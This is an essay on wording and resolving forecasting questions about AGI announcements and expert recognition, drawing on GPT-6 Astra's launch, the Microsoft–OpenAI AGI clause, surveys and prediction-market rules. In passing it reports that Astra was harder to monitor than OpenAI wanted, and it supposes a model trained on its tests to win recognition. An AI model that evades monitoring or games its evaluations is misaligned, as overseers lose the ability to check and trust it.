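### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 came close to meeting some of these rules. At a press briefing, its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

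Brockman also imagined people asking in a couple of years when AGI was created. He guessed "about this time" and added, "I think it might be about this model", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Brockman had gone a little further in an interview recorded before the launch and published the day after it (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was vaguer elsewhere in the interview where, according to *OpenAI总裁*, a Chinese summary by 卜, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

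Journalists covering the launch disagreed about what OpenAI had claimed. Constantin (2026) ran the headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed a weaker claim to the company, that Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported OpenAI as saying only that the model "meaningfully approximates" AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI. On its launch page, OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

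No is the better reading under Kalshi's OpenAI rule. "For me personally" presents the opinion as Brockman's own, and "the AGI era" describes a period rather than something OpenAI has attained. He also had the chance to confirm a formal declaration and did not. A trader holding Yes could reply that a company's president still represents it when giving a personal opinion, and that the rule does not include the word "formally". If Brockman had answered "yes", the market would probably have resolved Yes, even though Astra's abilities would have been the same.

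The any-company market also makes Huang's post relevant. The post was blunter than anything Brockman said, and it came from a chief executive. But Nvidia did not build Astra, and "any company officially announces AGI" most naturally means that a company announces its own AGI. If companies could announce each other's, any supplier or investor could settle the market with a post.

Under Polymarket's rules, Brockman clearly counts as an official representative, so the dispute would be about what he said. A trader could cite Constantin's headline for Yes and Horne's article for No, with Franzen's and Ruberry's coverage in between. A fallback to the consensus of news reports helps little when the reports disagree about the same briefing.

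The RAND question had expired a month earlier and did not count statements by companies, but its list deals well with this kind of language. Suppose a US cabinet secretary had used similar words in July. A formal announcement that "OpenAI has achieved AGI" would have been enough. "Welcome to the AGI era" probably would not, since it does not claim that anyone has achieved AGI. "For me personally, I do think we're there" would have failed because it is a personal opinion and does not use the term AGI.

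Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to have published a ruling on the September statements, and Polymarket's deadline is 31 December 2026. There seems to be no public record of how the RAND question resolved. No government is known to have made a qualifying declaration by 31 July, so it presumably resolved No.

An earlier, narrower Metaculus question avoided some of these difficulties. *Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?* attracted 121 forecasters and resolved No. Because it named the model, a general remark about the state of AI was not enough for a Yes. Naming the model would have mattered for Astra too. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. "We're there" could refer to Astra, to a stronger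 model inside the company or to the general state of the technology.

However, a 30-day window excludes any later change of mind. If OpenAI decided in 2028 that Astra had been AGI, as Brockman suggested people might, a question modelled on the GPT-5 one would already have closed. Kalshi's "before 2028" markets would also have resolved No, because they depend on the date of the announcement. The Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, by contrast, can resolve to a date years in the past.

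### Reasons to declare early, late or never

Publicity is the obvious reason to declare AGI early. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term, and predicted that every headline about the launch would use Brockman's greeting. Anthropic, Meta and Google had also announced model updates that week, so OpenAI was competing for attention. Nvidia, an OpenAI partner, makes the kind of chips that train these models. Astra's training used more than 100,000 of them, so Huang's customers have more reason to buy chips if they believe that training on this scale has produced AGI.

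A contract can also give a company a financial reason to declare AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft did so until April 2026, when a revision replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. A declaration now has fewer direct consequences for OpenAI, which may make executives more willing to use the term but gives the company less reason to make a formal declaration.

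Companies also have reasons to delay an announcement. Siegler thought that claims of AGI would feed a growing public backlash against AI. Fried reported that OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release for safety testing and had, for the first time, placed a model in its "critical" category for cybersecurity risk. The company also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than it would like. Formally claiming AGI would presumably have brought more scrutiny from regulators at a bad time.

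A company can also embarrass itself by claiming too much. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematics problems. The mathematician who maintained the list called this a serious misreading, because the model had found existing solutions in the literature. OpenAI deleted the post, according to Huxiu.

OpenAI's leaders disagree about how close the company is to AGI. About a week before the launch, Altman told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would be willing to call AGI. Around the same time, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the company 80% of the way there. Huxiu counted three answers from three executives within ten days. A resolver who accepted any senior executive's opinion as the company's would have had to choose among those answers.

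Altman's prediction matters for the Polymarket question, which also has a deadline of the end of 2026. But the market requires an announcement, so it could still resolve No if Altman is right and the system remains internal.

Some developers may never use the term AGI. Altman has called it an "irrelevant marketing term", though he has also discussed when OpenAI will reach AGI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI", which he describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre. If Anthropic announced that it had built powerful AI, the resolver of Kalshi's any-company market would have to decide whether that counted as announcing AGI. The RAND rule avoided this dispute by requiring the term AGI, but this excluded any achievement announced under another name, even one that many people would consider AGI or better.

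Governments have different motives. According to the background to the RAND question, the United States and China published competing AI plans within three days of each other in July 2025, and neither had claimed AGI. A minister who announces that a national company has achieved it gains prestige at little risk, because the company did the work and can be blamed if the claim turns out to be false. But an announcement could also alarm voters, increase pressure for regulation and encourage a rival country to speed up. A government that had AGI for military use would have a strong reason to keep it secret. These motives are plausible guesses, since no government is known to have faced the choice.

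A hedged statement may be a company's most attractive option. Brockman's words got OpenAI many of the headlines that a declaration would have, and the company could still say it had never made one. If other companies also prefer hedged statements, the people who resolve announcement questions will have to judge many more of them. Question writers could settle most of these cases by listing examples in advance, as RAND did, and by stating whether an executive's personal opinion counts.

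### What an announcement shows about ability

A company's announcement is some evidence about its AI. The company's staff have used models that nobody outside has seen, and they know more than outsiders about how their models fail. A company that expected outsiders to test its claim would also be reluctant to make one they could easily disprove.

The September statements were hard to disprove because, as AGI Society pointed out, neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman gave one reason for his view: Astra can operate a computer, moving through spreadsheets, forms and web pages faster than a person. This is useful for office work, but it is a long way from matching people across cognitive tasks, and academics interviewed about the claim were sceptical.

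OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". If Brockman meant this, the company's results offer only limited support. It reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Developers design such tests to be difficult, so Astra could score 41.4% and still succeed at most ordinary work, but the score is little evidence that it outperforms people at most of it. Huxiu also reports that Astra can complete 12-hour tasks alone with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks at 80%, which is the more relevant figure for an employer who needs reliable work.

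An announcement is more convincing when outsiders can check it, as OpenAI's mathematical claims show. The October 2025 post gave no supporting evidence, and its claim failed when an expert examined it. In August 2026 the company announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems, and it published 249 pages of manuscripts, along with proofs that a computer could check, so readers did not have to trust OpenAI. A question could require an AGI announcement to come with a definition, a list of tests and access for outside evaluators. The question would then depend partly on tests, with the delays and disputes they involve.

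A statement is also stronger evidence when the speaker would have preferred not to make it. If Google conceded that OpenAI had achieved AGI, that would be more persuasive than a post from one of OpenAI's partners. The RAND rule counted only a government's claims for its own country and excluded a rival's admission, which would be stronger evidence. This matters to anyone using the forecast to learn about AI itself.

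Some invented numbers show how weak the link between announcements and ability can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company builds AGI before a deadline. If it does, there is a 40% chance that it announces AGI in time. If it does not, there is still a 10% chance of a premature announcement. The total chance of an announcement is then

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.13

The 13% chance of an announcement is close to the 10% chance of AGI itself, and within the range of 11% to 15% that The Information once reported from Kalshi and Polymarket for an OpenAI announcement in the following year. The similarity is misleading because only 4 of the 13 percentage points come from cases in which the company has AGI. After an announcement, the chance that AGI exists is therefore 0.04/0.13, or about 31%. If the deadline passes without an announcement, the chance falls only from 10% to about 7% (0.06/0.87),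 because on these numbers a company with AGI is more likely than not to miss the deadline for announcing it.

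## What "broadly recognised" can mean

A question that asks whether human-level AI will be "broadly recognised" before 2028 depends on agreement among a group of people, so a single remark like Brockman's about the AGI era cannot settle it alone. But the phrase does not specify who has to agree, what share of them must do so, how they should express it, how long the agreement has to last or how much dissent is acceptable. One Manifold market requires a "general consensus among independent experts", which narrows down only who has to agree.

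### Who has to agree, and how many

A rule could count the AI companies that recognise AGI, but only a handful build leading models, and each would be judging its own product or a competitor's. Academies and learned societies represent many more people, but a committee usually drafts their statements and may never write one about AGI. Surveys of researchers give an exact percentage, but it depends on whom the organisers invite and who replies. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent people optimistic about AI. Pollsters can ask the general public, who may apply a lower standard. Altman said in 2026, according to Information Age, that many people would look at current models and think AGI was already here.

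The required share depends on how the resolver treats people who are unsure. Suppose 48% of respondents say that human-level AI exists, 40% say it does not and 12% don't know. Those who say it exists are a majority of the people with an opinion (55%) but not of all respondents.

The form of recognition also matters. An open letter with 1,000 signatures does not show how many people refused to sign, while a survey or a vote counts both those who agree and those who disagree.

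A single survey can also pass by luck. If 48% of all researchers believe human-level AI exists, a random sample of 200 has about a 26% chance of showing a majority who believe it. If the organisers run the survey once a year for three years and opinion doesn't change, the chance of at least one such majority is about 60%. Requiring a majority in two surveys in a row would cut the chance of a false pass to about 7% for any given pair.

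"Broadly" presumably allows some dissent, but a bare majority would leave almost half the group unconvinced. Requiring "no significant dissent" would be very strict, because a few prominent critics could keep the question from resolving Yes for years.

### Three dates

A recognition question involves three dates: when a system reaches the human level, when the group recognises that it has, and when the question closes. Suppose a company releases a system in November 2027 that meets the question's definition of human-level AI. Most researchers doubt this at first and accept it only in June 2029. The outcome depends on which dates the question's rule uses.

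| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Recognition must come before 2028 | No |
| The system must exist before 2028, and recognition can come at any time | Yes, declared in 2029 |
| The system must exist before 2028, and recognition must come by the end of 2028 | No |
| The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system | November 2027 |
| The answer is the first year about which a yearly poll says Yes | 2029 |

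The second rule is closest to what most people want to know, but a question that uses it can never safely resolve No, because experts might decide in 2040 that a system from 2027 had qualified. Setting a final date for recognition, as the third rule does, fixes this but could miss recognition that comes after that date.

The last rule comes from Manifold's yearly poll market. Each January its creator runs a poll asking whether there was AGI in the previous year, and the market resolves to the first year that gets a majority. In this example, the first poll to get a majority would be the January 2030 poll about 2029. By then most respondents might say that AGI had existed since 2027, but the market would still resolve to 2029 because it has no way to revise earlier results.

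Experts can also decide, years later, that a system nobody had in mind when the question was written was human-level AI. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI. If most researchers came to agree in 2029, the question would resolve Yes under the second rule because of models that were on sale before many of the forecasters made their first forecast.

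Recognition can also come too early. Researchers might accept a system as human-level in December 2027 and change their minds in March 2028, after learning that the company had trained it on the tests. Under the first rule, the question would still resolve Yes unless the rule required the agreement to last.

### One named judge

Question writers have tried several substitutes for broad recognition, the simplest of which is one person's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. For one question, they forecast whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median forecasts.

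| Group (number who answered) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

These forecasts date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI experts' figures come from only five people. Despite discussion, the spread of those five people's forecasts roughly tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42%.

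A question of this kind is easy to resolve as long as the judge is willing to answer. But Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question with a 2100 deadline will need another judge, who may apply a different standard.

It is also unclear what standard the forecasters thought Bostrom would apply. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that could pass four tests, similar to those in the Metaculus questions, was 2060. Linear interpolation between their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 31% chance that Bostrom would have affirmed AGI by 2060, so they seem to have thought he would be harder to satisfy than the tests. But in a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI would be able to replace human labour entirely, or transform the world as much, by 2070, while the same interpolation gives a 42% chance that Bostrom would have affirmed AGI by that year. Perhaps they expected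 him to accept something well short of full replacement, but Hadshar points out that the forecasters' views look inconsistent, and more people answered the follow-up than the original question.

### Polls, consensus and peer review

Manifold's market relies on a yearly poll rather than one person's judgment. Its creator explains that people have proposed many criteria for AGI and nobody knows which one they will settle on, so future respondents will decide what the term means. This makes the market a good measure of how people use the word. If they start using "AGI" for something less demanding, the market will resolve sooner even if AI hasn't improved.

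The poll also depends on someone remembering to hold it. When the poll about 2024 was due, the creator was taking a break from the site, and a trader posted a replacement. The rules provide for a poll by the creator but don't specify whether a substitute counts. They exclude results produced by bots or other manipulation, but a trader who has bet on a particular year can presumably vote, and a few votes could decide a small poll.

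"Broadly recognised" can also mean scientific consensus. In autumn 2023 Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked experts and analysts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the 231 people who answered its questions about AGI, 45% thought this likely, 49% thought it unlikely and 6% did not know. The question set no threshold for consensus. Someone who expected AGI in 2030 but thought scientists would argue for decades about whether it had been achieved should have answered "unlikely", as should someone who thought AGI was impossible. The results therefore don't show how many respondents expected AGI itself.

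Another Manifold market, the one with conflicting rules about announcements after 2027, accepts "peer-reviewed publications establishing that AGI has been achieved" as an alternative to a company's announcement. Peer review normally means that a few specialists have checked a paper before a journal accepts it. Their approval is weak evidence of what other researchers think, and a small journal might publish a paper that most of the field rejects. Because the publications must be "establishing" the claim, the resolver also has to decide whether the paper is right. Review takes months, so a paper about a system released in the autumn of 2027 would probably not appear before the end of the year.

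### The Microsoft and OpenAI panel

For six months, a panel's verdict on AGI would have had direct financial consequences. OpenAI's early agreement with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights to technology developed before AGI. By 2023 the two companies had reportedly agreed that AGI would be achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

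On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from verification and Microsoft to lose, which was a good reason to give the decision to outsiders.

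The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain how the companies would choose them, what definition the panel would use, or how many members would have to agree. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how such a group could decide when human-level intelligence had arrived. The panel could also only verify a claim OpenAI had already made, so it could not have acted if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet.

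In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. Two months later they changed the agreement. Under the new terms, published in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

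A forecasting question that relied on this panel would have lost its source of evidence within six months. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends checking who wrote a definition of AGI, what they stand to gain, who certifies the result, who can verify it from outside and who can change the rules. Here the two companies with money at stake could abolish the procedure, and did so before the panel had ruled on anything.

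### The argument in *Nature*

The strongest academic claim that human-level AI already exists is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment that *Nature* invited and published in February 2026. Johnson, writing for the University of California, attributes it to four UC San Diego academics: Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. Their fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics.

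Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that general intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual has either, and that it does not require a humanlike mind or superhuman ability. People credit each other with general intelligence because of what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge AI the same way.

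They sort the evidence into three tiers: adequate conversation and basic literacy; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They conclude that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they wrote that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary".

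The argument changes which human it compares models with. Its definition refers to almost everything "a human" can do, but its conclusion is that models are generally intelligent in the sense that individual humans are. A system could meet that standard and still perform worse than the professionals that many AGI questions use for comparison.

*Nature* also published a short reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who give a longer version in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on tests does not show this, because developers can train models for them. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In one experiment they cite, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did but stayed confident when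 the evidence was thin, whereas people became more cautious.

Some of their evidence is weaker than this experiment. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but a capable technology can have a small effect if companies adopt it slowly. They also describe AI's solutions to open mathematics problems as mostly fast recombination of existing techniques. That was reasonable in early 2026 but is harder to defend after August, when an OpenAI model solved ten open problems, including one that, according to Huxiu, had been open since 1999. Their point about reliability in unfamiliar situations does not depend on either claim.

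Philosophers who discussed the comment on Daily Nous raised other objections. Tim Maudlin repeated an old argument that a gigantic look-up table could in principle give the right reply to every typed question without being intelligent. If so, intelligence cannot consist of giving correct output. This matters if a forecasting question asks whether an AI is intelligent, but not if it asks whether the AI can match people's work, since a look-up table that did an accountant's job would still be doing the job. Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do and then call it biased to include tasks that require a body. Martin Peterson found the comment fairly convincing and pointed out that it had not been peer reviewed.

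*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question more than to the answer, and notes that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A resolver would need to decide whether the two terms mean the same thing. Even if they do, four academics on one side and three on the other show only that the matter is disputed, because they are not a sample of any wider group.

### Opinion after GPT-6 Astra

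The Brockman and Huang statements in September 2026 prompted a more systematic examination by the AGI Society, which lists an annual AGI conference and a journal among its activities. The society compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test (whether a machine creates something its designers cannot explain), Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test (whether a robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen) and the ten tasks in the wager between Marcus and Brundage.

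The results cover only some of the proposed dimensions. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many subjects. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the entry for Astra is "Prior GPT evidence", so the comparison relies on earlier models. AGI Society acknowledges that nobody has tested Astra directly on several of the other proposed dimensions, and it holds overall that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." A learned society that holds this view has little basis for certifying AGI, so a forecasting question that requires such certification could remain unresolved for a long time.

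Individual experts were divided. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI arrived when models "started to have language". Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, had been using Astra and said it only did things he could do himself, but faster. He didn't call it AGI because he thought it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from far less data. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

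Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. In a survey she could reasonably choose "no" or "don't know", and a resolver who dropped the "don't know" answers would lose this view.

Surveys offer only indirect evidence. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Fortune (March 2025) contrasted this result with predictions by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that AGI was close. But the respondents were judging a method, and they did so long before Astra existed. Someone who believes that scaling alone is not enough could still accept a later system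 as AGI if it combines scaling with something else.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, from April and May 2026, the median expert did not expect AGI until 2050. This strongly suggests that most of the panel did not think AGI existed that spring, at least under the institute's demanding definition. The survey also predates Astra. No major survey appears to include a direct question to AI researchers about whether human-level AI already exists, so applying a rule that requires most of them to say it does would require a new survey.

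### Whether expert agreement is good evidence

People who use a recognition criterion usually care about AI itself, and they treat experts' agreement as evidence about it. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. AI researchers know more than most people about what AI systems can do.
2. They mean roughly the same thing by "human-level", and they keep to that meaning.
3. Their mistakes are mostly independent, so they don't all err in the same direction.
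4. They are therefore unlikely to agree that human-level AI exists unless it does.

The first premise is mostly true, but AI researchers are not experts on the work of translators or accountants, and those outside AI companies cannot examine unreleased models. Sarma and colleagues add that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. This matters more for forecasts than for recognition, because a person judging an existing system can try it.

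The second premise is the weakest, because standards shift in both directions. Musser recounts that AI researchers used to redefine the boundary with each advance to keep machines on the other side, and that the leading companies are now trying to erase it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse optimists of weakening the definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses critics of tightening it, citing Marcus, who helped write the Hendrycks definition of AGI but then judged Astra by the ten tasks in his wager. Marcus did switch standards, but he agreed to the ten tasks at the end of 2024, before that definition came out, so he did not invent them in response to Astra.

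Experts may also agree about what a system does and disagree only about what to call it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI has arrived to people using different definitions without saying so. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definitions it considered, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic one gave no clear result for lack of evidence that AI had replaced workers. A single researcher did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally matters less than the finding that different definitions led to different verdicts on the same evidence.

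A question writer can answer both objections by printing a definition in the survey and asking whether a named system meets it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that even this would not give AGI a theoretical definition, because "human-level" is a "sociological comparison" with no standard set of people or tasks. A forecasting question doesn't need a theoretical definition, though, as long as respondents compare the same system with the same people on the same tasks.

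Commercial interest threatens the third premise. Walsh pointed out that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang's post was a reply to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, who had called the site's city "the birthplace of AGI". Companies also supply many of the definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) warns that a company's definition can become tied to what its own model does best. For example, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, suggested that some models had reached a kind of AGI, and supported this by comparing Claude's coding with that of the company's top engineers.

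An interested party can still be right, and sceptics have interests too. Marcus, for example, has a bet and a public reputation for doubting such claims. Excluding people who work for AI developers or own shares in them would remove the most obvious bias, but the remaining experts still wouldn't be independent, because they read the same test results. If 11 experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right about 92% of the time. If they all rely on the same score, the majority is no more reliable than a single expert, because a misleading score would make them all wrong.

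If the definition is fixed and respondents are disinterested, broad agreement that human-level AI exists is a reasonable basis for concluding that it does, because the agreement would otherwise be hard to explain. Continued disagreement is much weaker evidence that it does not exist. Huxiu argues that the dispute over Astra shows AGI has not arrived, because the arguments would stop if it had. But people have argued for centuries about contested terms such as "art" and "democracy" without lacking examples of either, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests that "intelligence" may be a similar term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of experts agreeing within a year is 30% if human-level AI exists and 2% if it does not. Agreement would then multiply the odds that it exists by 15 (0.30/0.02), while continued disagreement would multiply them by only about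 0.7 (0.70/0.98).

### A checkable rule

A vague rule might read, "Resolves Yes if human-level AI is broadly recognised before 1 January 2028." The version below uses two surveys of researchers to settle what that rule leaves open, and all its clauses must hold for a Yes. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* follows the same principle when it grades its own predictions, counting every condition and not just the easiest. However, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the latest edition, from October 2026, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. That prediction therefore has no conditions to grade.

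| Clause | What it costs |
|---|---|
| The survey names one AI system that outside testers have been able to use since 1 September 2027 | Excludes secret systems and anything released in the last four months of the year |
| Respondents say whether it does at least as well as the median professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Ignores other meanings of "human-level", and respondents have to estimate because nobody has tested every occupation |
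| The organiser draws respondents at random from researchers who published at three named AI conferences in 2026 | Leaves out economists, psychologists and the professionals whose work is in question |
| Nobody takes part who works for, or has invested in, an AI developer or its suppliers | Loses many of the people who know the systems best |
| At least 400 people answer anonymously, and two-thirds of them say Yes, with "don't know" counting against | Resolves No even if 60% of researchers are convinced |
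| Surveys in October and December 2027 both reach that share | Doubles the expense and misses a late change of opinion |
| If the named organiser fails to complete either survey, the platform annuls the question | Leaves every forecast unscored |

A platform could defend a threshold of 60% or 75% as well as one of two-thirds. With 400 respondents, a two-thirds threshold protects well against a false Yes. If 62% of eligible researchers were convinced, a single survey would have about a 3% chance of reaching two-thirds, and two independent surveys would almost never both reach it. But requiring both surveys to pass makes a false No more likely when support is real but not overwhelming. If 70% were convinced, each survey would pass about 93% of the time, so at least one of the two would fall short about 14% of the time.

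None of the events of 2026 would have satisfied this rule. The *Nature* comment, Huang's post and Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 might have influenced researchers' answers, but the resolver would only have to read two percentages.

The rule follows the literal wording, so the recognition must come before 2028. Under it, the system released in November 2027 and accepted in June 2029 gets a No. Someone who wants to know whether such a system will exist before 2028 could move the surveys to late 2029 and ask about any system that outside testers could use by 31 December 2027. The same example would then get a Yes. Forecasters would wait almost two more years for their scores, and the company might have withdrawn the model by then, leaving respondents to judge it from old test results and memory.

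## Who rules on the outcome, and what happens when they cannot

Someone has to declare the result of even a carefully worded question. For most questions it makes little difference who decides, but AGI questions often leave the resolver a real choice.

### Metaculus

Metaculus' *Question writing*, a guide for authors, does not allow a question to let its author or other users resolve it. Manifold's yearly poll on AGI therefore could not run on Metaculus in its present form. Metaculus' *Question checklist* says administrators should normally rely on something a third party has published or on their own discretion.

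Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read them carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. Administrators can clarify an open question, but they prefer to do so early, because a late clarification can change the meaning of forecasts already made. An objection first raised after the question closes needs stronger evidence. Administrators can also correct a resolution if they later find it was wrong.

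Since April 2023, Metaculus has labelled a question that ends without an outcome "ambiguous" if the facts are unclear and "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question does not provide for them. If a company said that a secret model could do any office job, and no outsider could examine it, "ambiguous" would fit. If anyone could test the model, and it matched the median adult but not experts, "annulled" might fit a question that specified only "human-level" AI. The labels overlap, since a missing source of evidence can lead to either. Metaculus resolved the question about the Loebner silver medal as ambiguous, but "annulled" might also have suited it, because nobody doubted that the contest had ended.

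Metaculus also annuls some questions that have no realistic way to resolve No. For example, "Will experts ever accept a system released before 2028 as AGI?" could resolve Yes at any time, but there is no date on which it would resolve No. Forecasters can answer 99% without risk if they are scored only when the question resolves Yes.

Sometimes annulment is planned from the start. In *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, Metaculus asked forecasters to estimate the date of AGI if the answer was Yes and if it was No. The estimates were May 2030 for Yes and April 2028 for No. The condition resolved No, so Metaculus annulled the 2030 forecast, and its accuracy can never be measured.

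### Kalshi and Polymarket

On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events have met the rules, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Platforms settle thousands of markets a month, so some are bound to depend on odd cases. For example, a market on whether Iran's Ali Khamenei would lose power covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which the column says might include being stuck in a lift for half an hour.

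A trader who disagrees can ask Kalshi for a review or complain to its federal regulator, but Kalshi both wrote the rule and applied it. It can also split the payment between Yes and No, as it did for Cardi B's halftime appearance, and could presumably do the same if an executive made an ambiguous claim to have achieved AGI.

Polymarket's international site uses a system called UMA, which works in four steps:

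1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit.
2. Anyone who disagrees has about two hours to challenge it by matching the deposit. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
3. A challenge normally leads to a new proposal. If someone challenges that as well, the question goes to a vote.
4. People who have staked UMA tokens vote, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their stake.

Votes count in proportion to tokens, so a few large holders can outvote everyone else, especially when turnout is low. If only 40% of tokens are used to vote, a voter who owns 15% of all tokens casts 37.5% of the votes. That voter may also have bet on the market. In March 2025 traders accused a large holder of swinging the vote on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. The market settled as Yes although nobody had signed a deal. Polymarket admitted that the result went against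 its users' expectations but refused refunds, because it did not consider this a market failure.

Voters in the minority lose money whether or not they are right. The usual defence of this system is that it penalises dishonest voters if most of the others are honest. The penalty works well when the facts are plain, but much less well when the rule is vague. Suppose the vote is on whether "Welcome to the AGI era" was an announcement of AGI. Someone who thinks it was not, but expects most people to vote Yes, does better by voting Yes.

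### The AGI markets that lost their creator

Manifold began with almost no protection against a bad resolution. An early Manifold FAQ answered "Nothing" to the question of what happens if a creator resolves a market incorrectly or never resolves it. Co-founder James Grugett argued that anyone who dislikes a creator's decisions can stop betting in that creator's markets. Manifold now overrules resolutions that break its community guidelines. Its guidance for moderators is meant to balance the creator's autonomy against speed and clarity. Under that guidance, creators count as inactive after two weeks without a bet, a comment or a new market, and moderators can resolve some of their markets if the answer is obvious.

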